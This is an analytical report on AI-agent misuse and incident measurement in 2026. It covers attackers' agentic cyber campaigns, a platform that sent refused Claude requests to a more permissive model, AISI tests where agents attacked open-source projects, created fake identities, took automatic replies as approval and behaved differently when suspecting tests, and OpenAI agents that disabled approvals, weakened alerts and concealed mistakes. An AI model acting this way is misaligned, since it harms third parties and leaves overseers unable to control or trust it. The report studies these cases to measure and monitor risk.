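Google also found what it believes is the first zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that criminals developed with AI. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, and Google says its discovery may have stopped them. Google inferred AI's role from the style of the code, which included an invented severity rating, and does not think the criminals used its Gemini models.

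The operator cases are rarer and more worrying. The table shows five from Anthropic's September report.

| Attacker | Organisations targeted | Work the agents did | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| French-speaking political hacker working alone | 42 | Scouting, reviewing code and checking findings | Internal access to at least 14 |
| Suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | A software company and its customers | Nearly all of it | Data from about 200 customer organisations |
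| Russian-speaking extortionist | About 30 AI companies in four days | Finding and testing weaknesses without supervision | No access to the unreleased Claude model the attacker wanted |
| Espionage group linked to Russia | More than 20 | Rebuilding its tools when security software detected them | Over 300,000 national identity records |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two students | About 50 | Collecting documents on a schedule and looking for unknown software flaws | Student data and citizens' records |

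Anthropic warns that these cases are not typical of misuse, because it chose the most notable ones. People also still made the decisions that mattered most to them, including whom to attack and how to profit. In the Russian espionage case, a person made each targeting decision, although scheduled jobs kept collecting stolen data automatically. Microsoft had described one part of that campaign, aimed at hotel guests, in a July report. That report is some independent evidence that the attacks happened, but the account of what the agents did comes from Anthropic.

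More autonomy did not always mean more damage. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. Agents mainly let an attacker attack more victims at once, and the harm to each victim still depends on what the attacker can access.

The rise of the operator role is also difficult to measure. Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33 per cent in the first half of their study to 56 per cent in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this. They also included only accounts with enough recorded activity to classify, which favours accounts that do more. Still, the attackers' requests changed in the same direction, with fewer for standalone malware and more for work inside networks they had already entered.

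### Fraud and influence

Fraud depends on conversation, which language models already do well, so a fraudster can leave much of the work to an agent without having to hack anything. Anthropic found a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps, advertised the people on them as real, and charged users to keep talking. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.4 million messages to at least 25,000 people. The studio also used real workers, roughly one for every three personas, for video calls and other tasks the AI could not do.

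In other fraud cases, AI was a tool and a person still ran the operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes romance and investment scams in which criminals used ChatGPT to write more engaging messages with fewer of the mistakes that give away a foreign writer. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* sums up the cases as AI added to long-standing tactics. The dating apps suggest that fraudsters could easily move from using AI as a tool to having it run the scam, because most of the work was sending messages.

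Influence operations have gained less from AI. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts commented on them. Hardly any real readers responded, and Anthropic found the same in most of its nine influence cases. The operations that reached the most real people did so through state media, such as a radio station in the Central African Republic that a Russian operator supplied with scripts. Google Threat Intelligence Group also saw no breakthrough in influence campaigns that used Gemini.

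The likely reason is that these campaigns already had enough text but too few people who trusted them, and making articles easier to produce does not change that. Anthropic also catches some operations before they find an audience, so its cases probably understate how many people a finished campaign could reach.

Automation may help influence campaigns more with routine work than with writing the articles themselves. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several social media platforms and manage their interactions. The same accounts also used it to polish their internal work reports. An influence operation whose staff file reports resembles an ordinary office, so it may adopt new tools at a similar pace.

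### When bans stop helping

Banning an account helps only while the attacker needs something the provider controls, and even then the effect can be brief. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life scientists covert access to Claude in countries Anthropic does not serve. Anthropic considered some of these scientists' virus research dangerous. The operator was back within days. When Claude would refuse a request, the platform sent it to a more permissive model from another company.

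Sometimes a ban comes after the attacker has got what he wanted. A consultant who probably worked with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to design a system for monitoring about 25 million phone lines. Anthropic banned him, but the finished system runs on locally installed AI models, so the ban could not disable it.

Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, then run it on a private machine where no company can watch or ban the user. Until 2026 the main reassurance was that these models were well behind the best closed ones. In July, the UK AI Security Institute measured the gap at four to seven months for two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

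On 70 short AISI tests of specific cyber skills, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro about as well as one released five months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the strongest models at cyber work even when it was released. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the strongest closed models on long attacks.

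The comparison with Opus 4.5 gives a rough estimate of how long the bans on GTG-1002 were useful. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, two months after Anthropic detected the campaign, so the group had been using an older model. If Opus 4.5 was at least as good at attacks as the models before it, then by the time GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, about nine months after the bans, any group could download a model as capable as the one GTG-1002 had used. The group would still need software to coordinate the agents, but free versions are available, and several of the attackers in Anthropic's September report used them.

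The same reasoning applies to other bans. If an open-weight model catches up with a closed one after four to seven months, and a provider bans an attacker three months after the closed model's release, the attacker loses that level of capability for one to four months. The loss may last longer if the attacker is unwilling to run their own model or lacks the hardware. The ban also blocks access to the next closed model, so the attacker stays some months behind defenders who can use the newest systems.

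The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so the tests don't show that either model could break into a well-guarded bank. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer networks than tasks. However, it did little to optimise the open-weight models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites external data that put the gap in general capability at four to eight months, which makes the cyber estimate more plausible.

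Price may matter as much as the capability gap between models. One long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Most would stall earlier than the Opus 4.5 attempt, but an attacker who tolerates failure might still prefer them.

The gap could also shrink. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI developers, including DeepSeek, of secretly collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. Its research suggests that a model trained this way can gain dangerous cyber abilities even if the answers contain little about hacking, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants action against them, so its account needs independent confirmation.

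Providers can still protect their newest models from misuse for a time. None of the attackers in Anthropic's cyber cases used its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, which have stronger safeguards. But in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, they would match these two models between August and November. AISI cautions that its result does not predict this, because the new jumps may be harder to copy.

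Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to strengthen basic protections and use AI in their defence. AISI treats the gap of four to seven months as time for defenders to prepare, but this is not long. A hospital that replaces its computers every few years, for example, will not replace many of them in that time.

### The attackers nobody counts

Nobody knows what share of attackers use agents, so we can't say whether attackers adopt them faster than firms do. Anthropic found all 832 accounts in its sample through their use of Claude, and criminals don't answer business surveys. Attackers who have never used an AI model appear in none of these reports.

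The freedom each side gives its agents is easier to compare. GTG-1002 let its agents work for hours between short reviews. In the same year, Pan and colleagues found that most of the firms' agents they studied stopped for a person within ten steps. But this compares the most ambitious known attacker with ordinary firms. Legitimate heavy users, such as the busiest of OpenAI's own staff, give their agents at least as much freedom as GTG-1002 did. The typical banned attacker asks Claude Code for help with malware and supervises it much as other programmers do.

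Agent adoption seems to be as uneven among attackers as among everyone else. But the leading attackers have already given agents high-consequence work, such as taking over other people's systems, while banks and hospitals mostly have not. Within a year of detecting GTG-1002, Anthropic had seen the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to one person with stolen keys. This evidence supports the view that a small group of heavy users determines when agentic risks arrive, at least for cyberattacks, but it does not show that most criminals have changed how they work.

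The reports make attacks look more autonomous than they usually are, because companies publish the striking cases and see what the AI did more clearly than what people did. They also undercount attacks, because companies miss careful attackers and can't observe those who run their own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that one group may use several AI models at different stages, so each provider may see only a part of the operation that looks harmless.

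A simple calculation shows how badly this can mislead anyone who follows the number of cases over time. The number of groups that providers catch is roughly

groups caught = active groups × share on monitored platforms × share of those detected

Suppose 1,000 groups use agents for attacks, 80 per cent of them on monitored platforms. If providers detect a quarter of the groups on those platforms, they catch 200. A year later, 2,000 groups use agents for attacks, but only 40 per cent of them are on monitored platforms. If providers still detect a quarter of those, they again catch 200, although the number of attackers has doubled.

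Evidence from victims does not have this weakness, because a break-in leaves traces whichever model the attacker used. Attack code can also be evidence of AI use, as with the zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI. But investigators can recognise AI-written code only if it has features typical of AI, and an attacker can remove them.

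## Whether incidents are rising faster than agent use

The number of attackers that providers catch can stay flat while the real number doubles. For accidents and loss of oversight, the number of known incidents can also rise while agents get safer. For example, if incidents rise fourfold and use rises fivefold, the incident rate falls by a fifth.

The number of incidents still matters, because four times as many people suffer the consequences and an insurer pays four times as many claims. The number of incidents per use shows whether better models and tighter settings are working.

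### Flights, miles and tool calls

Aviation authorities calculate accident rates per flight-hour or per departure. The choice matters because many airline accidents happen around take-off and landing, and a 40-minute flight has one of each, as does an ocean crossing. A long-haul airline can therefore look safer per flight-hour than a regional one whose pilots are equally good.

The same problem arises with agents. Suppose a new version of the bookkeeper's agent checks its work and makes 50 tool calls for each invoice instead of five. If it still pays one invoice in a thousand twice, the error rate per invoice is unchanged, but the rate per tool call has fallen by 90 per cent. For mistaken payments, dividing by irreversible calls alone avoids this, because the extra checks don't add payments. For loss of oversight, unattended agent-hours are a better denominator, because the opportunity for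 it grows with the time an agent runs unattended.

Incident counts can mislead when the amount of use isn't published too, as automated driving shows. Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving, but it does not publish them as a rate per mile. A company that doubles its mileage then tends to look twice as dangerous, even if its crash rate hasn't changed. Outsiders can calculate a rate only for companies that also publish their mileage.

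Calculating an incident rate for agents requires counts of both incidents and use, but different parties hold them. A model developer logs the tool calls that agents make on its systems but rarely learns what happened next. If an agent makes a duplicate payment for a building firm, the firm can see the mistake on its bank statement, but it makes too few payments to estimate an error rate. Nobody has published both counts together for ordinary use.

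### What the public counts contain

In July 2026, agents that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page lists them all as a single incident, number 1633. Someone else could fairly count ten incidents, one for each test run that produced the actions, or 19, one for each action. If the database's editors split events more finely next year, their total will rise even if agents behave as before.

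The OECD runs a monitor that labels events in press coverage as incidents or hazards and summarises them with AI. One entry, *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), concerns people who got into a restricted model through a contractor. According to the entry, the article described no actual harm, and people, not an agent, broke the rules. A total from this monitor therefore covers far more than incidents caused by agents, and it also depends on what journalists find interesting.

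METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is narrower. By June it listed 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of them with elements of both overreach and deception. METR adds cases as it finds them, so the total depends partly on how hard its staff have looked.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Scheming in the Wild* comes closest to measuring a trend. It found 698 incidents in more than 180,000 transcripts that people had shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026, and the count rose 4.9-fold over the period, according to oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*. Dividing incidents by transcripts gives about 0.4 per cent, but this is not an incident rate, because people share transcripts that struck them, and a bank whose agent paid the wrong supplier is unlikely to post the record.

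The rise is easier to interpret if one separates three things that can cause it:

reported incidents = agent use × incident rate × share of incidents reported

Weekly users of OpenAI's Codex grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. If overall agent use grew about as fast between October and March, the 4.9-fold rise in incident reports only kept pace with it. If news coverage also made people twice as likely to post an incident, the number of incidents relative to agent use would have halved.

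After March, incident reports seem to have grown more slowly than agent use. The Centre's daily count in early August was only 8 per cent above its March peak, while Codex users had roughly tripled between March and June alone. Reported incidents per user therefore fell by about two thirds, if Codex is representative of agent use in general. Part of that fall may be because people got used to incidents such as deleted folders and were less likely to post about them in August than in February.

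The public counts do not support the claim that incidents are rising faster than agent use, and from March onwards they suggest that incidents rose more slowly than use. They are too weak to show that agents have become safer, because nobody has measured how the share of incidents that get reported has changed.

### Rates from controlled runs

AISI knows how many runs it started, so it can calculate how often incidents occur in its tests. In the July test, it had seven models attack two simulated company networks in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents targeting real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

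Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2 per cent. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be a good deal higher or lower. A standard way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval, where *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For the July test, this gives (0.0977 ± 0.0512) / 1.0315, or roughly 4.5 to 14.4 per cent. That range is too narrow, because the formula assumes that the runs were independent, and they were not. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used those accounts.

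The 8.2 per cent is also an average over very different models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, out of its total of 43 (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for one out of 35 (3 per cent), and the other five models for none out of 44. If AISI had run Mythos 5 more often, the overall rate would have been higher without any change in how the models behave.

The 8.2 per cent rate cannot be applied to ordinary use, because AISI had asked the agents to hack. It gave them open internet access to download tools and switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. OpenAI adds that AISI had not explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. If the same rate held for the bookkeeper's weekly payment run, her agent would attack a third party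 about four times a year. With millions of people using agents every week, attacks at that rate would have been noticed.

AISI then built a simulation to measure how often the behaviour recurs. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) placed models in 100 invented hacking challenges while another AI model simulated the network, the websites and the people. Most challenges began with a summary of earlier attempts that had all failed. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved project in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Some runs ended before the agent had finished, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

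Souly and colleagues took the ten challenges in which Astra had attacked most often and added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. This more than sixfold drop was larger than the gap between Astra and Sol, which was less than fivefold.

In the same ten challenges, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82 per cent of runs. Each time it received an automatic reply to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44 per cent of runs it took this as approval. Oversight could fail in the same way at a firm that answers its agents' questions with an automatic default message.

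In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later ran the 100 challenges with eight models. The table's July column shows runs with any unsanctioned action, while the simulation figures cover only attempts to deliver malicious code. A dash means AISI gave no separate figure.

| Model | July test, live internet | September simulation | Follow-up simulation |
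|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | – | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% | 6.3% | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 29.2% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | – | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 21% | – | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | – | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 0% |

The two simulations gave very similar results for Astra and Sol, so the test seems repeatable. But Mythos 5 attacked almost three times as often in the simulation as on the live internet, even though the simulation used a stricter definition. AISI had designed the challenges to resemble the situation in which Mythos 5 had misbehaved.

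Rates rose with each newer OpenAI model and fell in the Anthropic models that came after Mythos 5. Both trends may be exaggerated. In 89 per cent of runs, Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked more freely than it would have on the real internet. The later Anthropic models more often suspected they were being tested, which may account for some of their restraint.

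In a different kind of test, the two OpenAI models rank in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports a simulation in which OpenAI's graders raised 34 serious flags against Astra over 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 against Sol. If Sol did the same number of tasks, that is about one in 1,600 for Astra and one in 740 for Sol. In one flagged case, an agent extracted a service's credentials to read Slack messages. In another, an agent scheduled an automation after turning off the requirement for approval of each action.

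Astra's rate was less than half of Sol's in OpenAI's test but more than four times Sol's in AISI's. OpenAI's test is probably the better guide for a firm that gives its agents routine work, although OpenAI ran it on its own model. AISI's test matters more when an agent cannot complete its task by permitted means.

### What a clean record still allows

Several models in these tests never misbehaved, but that only loosely limits their true incident rate. If each run independently has a chance *p* of an incident, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5 per cent. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

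The five other models in the July test had no incidents in 44 runs, but their true rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent. That is more than twice the rate AISI observed for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the test cannot show that those models are safer than Sol. Opus 5.5 had no incidents in 300 simulated runs, so its true rate could be as high as about 1 per cent. But those runs covered only 100 challenges, each attempted three times. If repeated runs of one challenge nearly always end the same way, the upper limit is closer to 3 per cent.

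US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an automated car is no deadlier than one death per 100 million miles, a company would have to drive it about 300 million miles without a death. By the same calculation, a firm would need about 300,000 correct payments in a row to show that its agent sends fewer than one payment in 100,000 to the wrong account. At 200 payments a month, that would take 125 years. If 10,000 such firms pooled their records, it would take less than five days.

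The rule also assumes that the test resembles real use. GPT-5.5 made no attacks in 500 runs, but its reasoning mostly attributed this to practical obstacles, and seldom to the attack being harmful or out of bounds. Without those obstacles, it might attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Developers can search far larger samples than any outside tester. After break-ins by its agents, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. If that result is taken at face value, the rule of three puts the rate of further incidents that severe below about one in three million flagged transcripts.

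That limit holds only if the reviewer recognises incidents. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its routine monitor would probably have missed one of the known cases, because Mythos 5 had used invalid arguments in its reasoning to justify the attack. If a reviewer misses half of all incidents, the limit doubles. If it always misses one kind of incident, reviewing more transcripts cannot set a limit on how often that kind occurs.

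### Near-misses as early warning

Because accidents are rare, aviation also collects near-misses. In the United States, NASA has run a confidential reporting system since the 1970s that lets pilots describe a mistake without sending the report to the authority that licenses them. Near-misses are far more common than crashes, so patterns become visible sooner.

The July incident was a near-miss, since AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm. The agents failed for reasons that may not last. In the later simulation, Mythos 5's attempts often stalled when it could not get an email account or pass CAPTCHAs, and a more capable model may manage both. In July, people also helped stop the attack. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI writes that the margin between failure and success was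 narrow in several cases.

A near-miss can also be turned into a test. AISI built a simulation of its incident within two months, which let it compare models, vary the instructions and calculate rates. It could not have done this with a single case. But a test built from a known incident mostly finds incidents of that kind. Souly and colleagues looked for one specific type of attack and think it very unlikely that they found all the relevant misbehaviour.

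Counting near-misses is less useful than studying them. The count rises when a company searches harder or reports more honestly, so the most careful developer can look like the most dangerous. California had a similar problem when it required companies testing self-driving cars to report each time a human driver had to take over. Each company decided which takeovers counted, so their figures were hard to compare.

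Minor incidents can also have different causes from disasters. Before an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, the refinery's rate of personal injuries was low, and investigators later concluded that this had misled the company about the danger of an explosion. Slips and falls have little to do with pressure in a tower of flammable liquid. Similarly, a fall in duplicate payments would be weak evidence about whether agents are tampering with their monitors.

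Warnings may also stop as agents become harder to monitor. As of June, none of the 44 cases in METR's catalogue involved an agent that effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcript. In October, OpenAI disclosed that its coding agents had weakened or switched off internal alerts, so any reassurance from the catalogue held for a few months at most.

A timely warning helps only if someone acts on it. A 21 July post on AISI's *Blog* reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Four days later, agents began the unsanctioned actions in an evaluation with open internet access. AISI acknowledges that it had accepted that access as a reasonable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

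The most useful question about a near-miss is therefore whether an agent has done something new. The first agent to disable an alert is more informative than the hundredth to delete a folder, although both add equally to an incident count. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), takes this approach. It places the summer's incidents at level 2 of IST's loss-of-control scale because of what the agents did, including deception and acquiring resources without authorisation.

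### Why rates say little about the largest harms

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a one-in-100 chance each year that agents stop a country's payments for a week, at a cost of €10 billion. The expected loss is €100 million a year, about the same as from 33,000 duplicate payments of €3,000 each. But the chance of ten years without such a stoppage is 90 per cent (0.99¹⁰), so ten years without one would barely help to distinguish a one-in-100 risk from no risk.

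Even a large amount of agent activity can provide little evidence about some faults, because agents that run on the same model can fail together. If only a rare instruction triggers a fault in the model, a billion tool calls without that instruction provide almost no evidence about it. Those calls may amount to only a few trials of the shared fault, even though they count as a billion trials for small, unrelated mistakes.

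Records also go out of date quickly, because developers replace their leading models within months, whereas an aircraft type can fly for decades. In December AISI reported on tests in a simulated company network with strong defences, where GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every run. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target systems in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than intended. Still, tests on Sol alone would have given a rate of zero, and the rule of three would not have helped, because it puts an upper limit on the rate only for the model tested.

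An analyst can instead estimate how often each step towards a very large harm happens, because each step is more common than the harm itself. Suppose an agent tries to attack a payment system in one run in 100, gets past the defences in one attempt in 100 and goes unnoticed in one success in 100. Multiplying these rates gives one run in a million. This is valid only if each later rate comes from agents that have already passed the earlier steps. An agent skilled enough to break into a payment system is probably also better than most at avoiding notice. If it went unnoticed half the time, the risk would be one run in 20,000.

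## Deployment measures worth tracking

Incident rates only measure harm that has already happened, and for rare disasters they may come too late to help. Earlier warning requires measuring how people deploy agents. A good measure changes before harm occurs, is affordable to collect, and is hard for the people who report it to manipulate.

Few measures pass all three tests. OpenAI admits that the amount of code its research teams write is easy to count but hard to interpret, while the success rate of agents on research tasks may be more useful but is difficult to measure well. The same trade-off exists with payments, where the tools that developers publish are easy to count but hardly anyone can count the payments that agents get wrong.

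### Eight candidates

The table compares eight measures, with the latest published figure in brackets where one exists.

| Measure | What it counts | Who holds the data | Main risk | Leads or lags | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest unattended runs | How long the longest 0.1% of runs last (about 42 minutes in Claude Code, early 2026) | Companies whose product runs the agent | Loss of oversight | Leads | Faster models and parallel agents shorten runs |
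| Share of unattended actions | Tool calls with no person involved (at least 27% among Anthropic's API customers) | Companies that build agents; partly model developers | Accidents | Leads | New users dilute the average; careless approval counts as supervision |
| Share of irreversible actions | Tool calls that nobody can undo (0.8%) | Model developers and the firms affected | Accidents | Leads | A 26-cent payment counts as much as a large one |
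| Payment-capable tools | Public servers with payment functions (1,578) | Anyone who searches public code | Accidents and fraud | Leads by a long way | Includes tools nobody uses, misses private ones |
| Publicly reachable agents | OpenClaw control pages open to the internet (63,070) | Security companies that scan the internet | Misuse | Leads | Depends on the scanning method; misses agents on default settings |
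| Agent-hours per human hour at AI developers | Agents' running time divided by staff working time (3.1 at OpenAI) | The developers | Loss of oversight | Leads | Counts failed work; rises if staff leave |
| Share of attacks run by agents | Attacks in which an agent did most of the work (no reliable figure) | Victims, investigators and AI developers | Misuse | Lags | Developers only see attackers who use their models |
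| Incident rate | Incidents divided by exposure (no figure for ordinary use) | Split between firms and developers | All three | Lags | Rises with better detection; depends on the unit of exposure |

The number of payment-capable tools gives the earliest signal, but it is only loosely connected to harm, because a developer can publish a hundred tools that nobody installs. Data on public tools also have a regional bias. About half of action-tool downloads came from the United States and only about 5 per cent from China, a gap that *How are AI agents used?* attributes partly to the Western user base of one of its sources. Growth in Chinese payment agents could therefore go largely unnoticed.

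The count of publicly reachable agents is the hardest measure to distort, because outsiders can collect it without asking the agents' owners. But it covers only one kind of carelessness, leaving an agent publicly reachable. A bookkeeper's agent could pay the wrong supplier without ever appearing in a scan.

The share of agent actions that are both unattended and irreversible is much more informative than the two separate shares, because the dangerous actions have both properties. Anthropic has classified the same tool calls for both, so it could probably publish this share without collecting new data.

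### When a measure falls while risk rises

Run times can fall even as people hand over more work. Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 generates text 2.5 times as fast as the ordinary version. If generating text takes up nearly all of a 45-minute run, fast mode cuts it to 18 minutes. If the user then gives the agent jobs twice as large, the run takes 36 minutes, a fifth less than the original, even though twice as much work goes unchecked along the way. Anthropic points out that subagents, helpers that an agent starts to work alongside it, have the same effect. Counting the actions between human interventions would avoid most of this problem, because a faster model takes the same number of actions.

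An influx of new users can lower the share of actions that agents take unattended even as the number of those actions rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people each have agents take 1,000 actions a month, 40 per cent of them unattended. Then 400,000 beginners join, each with 500 actions a month, 5 per cent of them unattended. If the first group's use doesn't change, the unattended share falls from 40 per cent to about 17 per cent, while unattended actions rise from 40 million to 50 million a month.

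| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All actions a month | 100 million | 300 million |
| Unattended actions a month | 40 million | 50 million |
| Unattended share | 40% | 17% |

Anyone who tracks only the share of actions that are unattended would conclude that people were supervising their agents much more closely, even though the number of unattended actions had risen by a quarter. A company can prevent this mistake by publishing both the number and the share, and by following the same group of users over time. It should also report different kinds of work separately. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's data, so a change in how programmers work could hide an increase in unattended financial work.

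The ratio of agent-hours to human hours is easier to interpret, because it shows how thinly people's attention is spread. At 3.1 agent-hours for every human hour, researchers who spent all their time watching agents could give each agent-hour about 19 minutes. In practice they have other work, so they can give it less. But if a fifth of the staff left and the agents carried on as before, the ratio would rise to about 3.9, so developers should publish the agent-hours and human hours separately.

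### Metrics for automated AI research

The most detailed proposal for measuring developers' own use of AI comes from Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They want to know how much of AI research AI systems are doing, whether this speeds up progress, and what it does to oversight. By oversight they mean that people understand the research process and exercise informed control over it. They are most concerned about the oversight gap:

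oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Automation can widen or narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which its human staff would not accept. But agents also produce more work to check, and researchers who no longer write code themselves may lose the knowledge they need to notice errors. Even a company with enough people and tools to supervise its agents may choose not to, because supervision costs money.

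Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics and judge how feasible each would be to collect and how sensitive the results would be.

| Metric | What it would show | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Whether models could do the work | High | Low |
| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the results | Moderate | Low to moderate |
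| Red-team tests of oversight | Share of deliberate sabotage that monitoring catches | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Misalignment tests | How readily models deceive, sabotage or cheat | High | Low to moderate |
| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Staff surveys | How much faster researchers think AI makes them | High | Low |
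| AI in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Low to moderate | High |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent directing and checking AI | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI-made work | Share of flawed work at each level of human review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
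| Researcher numbers and performance | Whether fewer people do the work | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Division of computing power | Split between training, internal agents and customers | Moderate to high | High |
| Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of research spending | High | Moderate |
| Permission lists | What agents may do without human review | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

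Chan and colleagues rate four metrics as highly feasible: research scores, misalignment tests, staff surveys and capital share. None of them shows how much oversight a company achieves, so a developer could publish all four and outsiders still couldn't tell whether anyone checks its agents' work.

Permission lists probably give the best early warning of any of these measures, because a company must authorize its agents to change production code or launch training runs before they can do so with its approval. Most companies must already make these decisions, so they would mainly have to write them down. But formal rules may not match practice. A list might require human approval for every change to production code while reviewers barely look at the changes.

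The defect metric would detect that. For a random sample of AI-made work, the company would record who reviewed it, any flaws, how serious they were and when someone found them. If reviewed code has as many serious flaws in production as unreviewed code, the reviews may be achieving little. The comparison needs care, though, because people tend to review the riskiest changes most closely, and those would have had more flaws anyway.

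In a red-team test, a company instructs an AI system to sabotage an experiment or insert a hidden backdoor, then records how often its monitoring detects the attempt. This measures whether the company could catch sabotage, but not how often agents attempt it unprompted.

Subversion incidents cover real attempts, including unsuccessful ones. For each, the company would record the date, the task, the model, its level of autonomy, how the company detected it and whether the agent seemed to be pursuing a goal or had only misunderstood its instructions. The apparent trend depends on whether incidents are dated by occurrence or disclosure. In September OpenAI disclosed six cases from the previous six months, including models that concealed mistakes and sought credentials they were not authorised to have, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. A chart by date of disclosure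 would show a sudden jump in September, while one by date of occurrence would spread the same cases over half a year.

Many of the metrics are most useful in combination. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI taking a larger part in high-stakes decisions while defects in AI-made work also increase. Likewise, a developer's internal agents may use more computing power because the company is growing. If their use grows faster than customers' use, automation is a likelier explanation.

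Anthropic published its own measures in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They cover how much AI research is done by AI, how well people and software oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists the three oversight measures as coverage (how much agent activity the company monitors), latency (how long it takes for a review to happen) and escalation rate (how often something gets flagged).

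Latency should include the time it takes to stop an agent. When OpenAI's model reached an outside chatbot in September, review was quick, but the run continued for hours.

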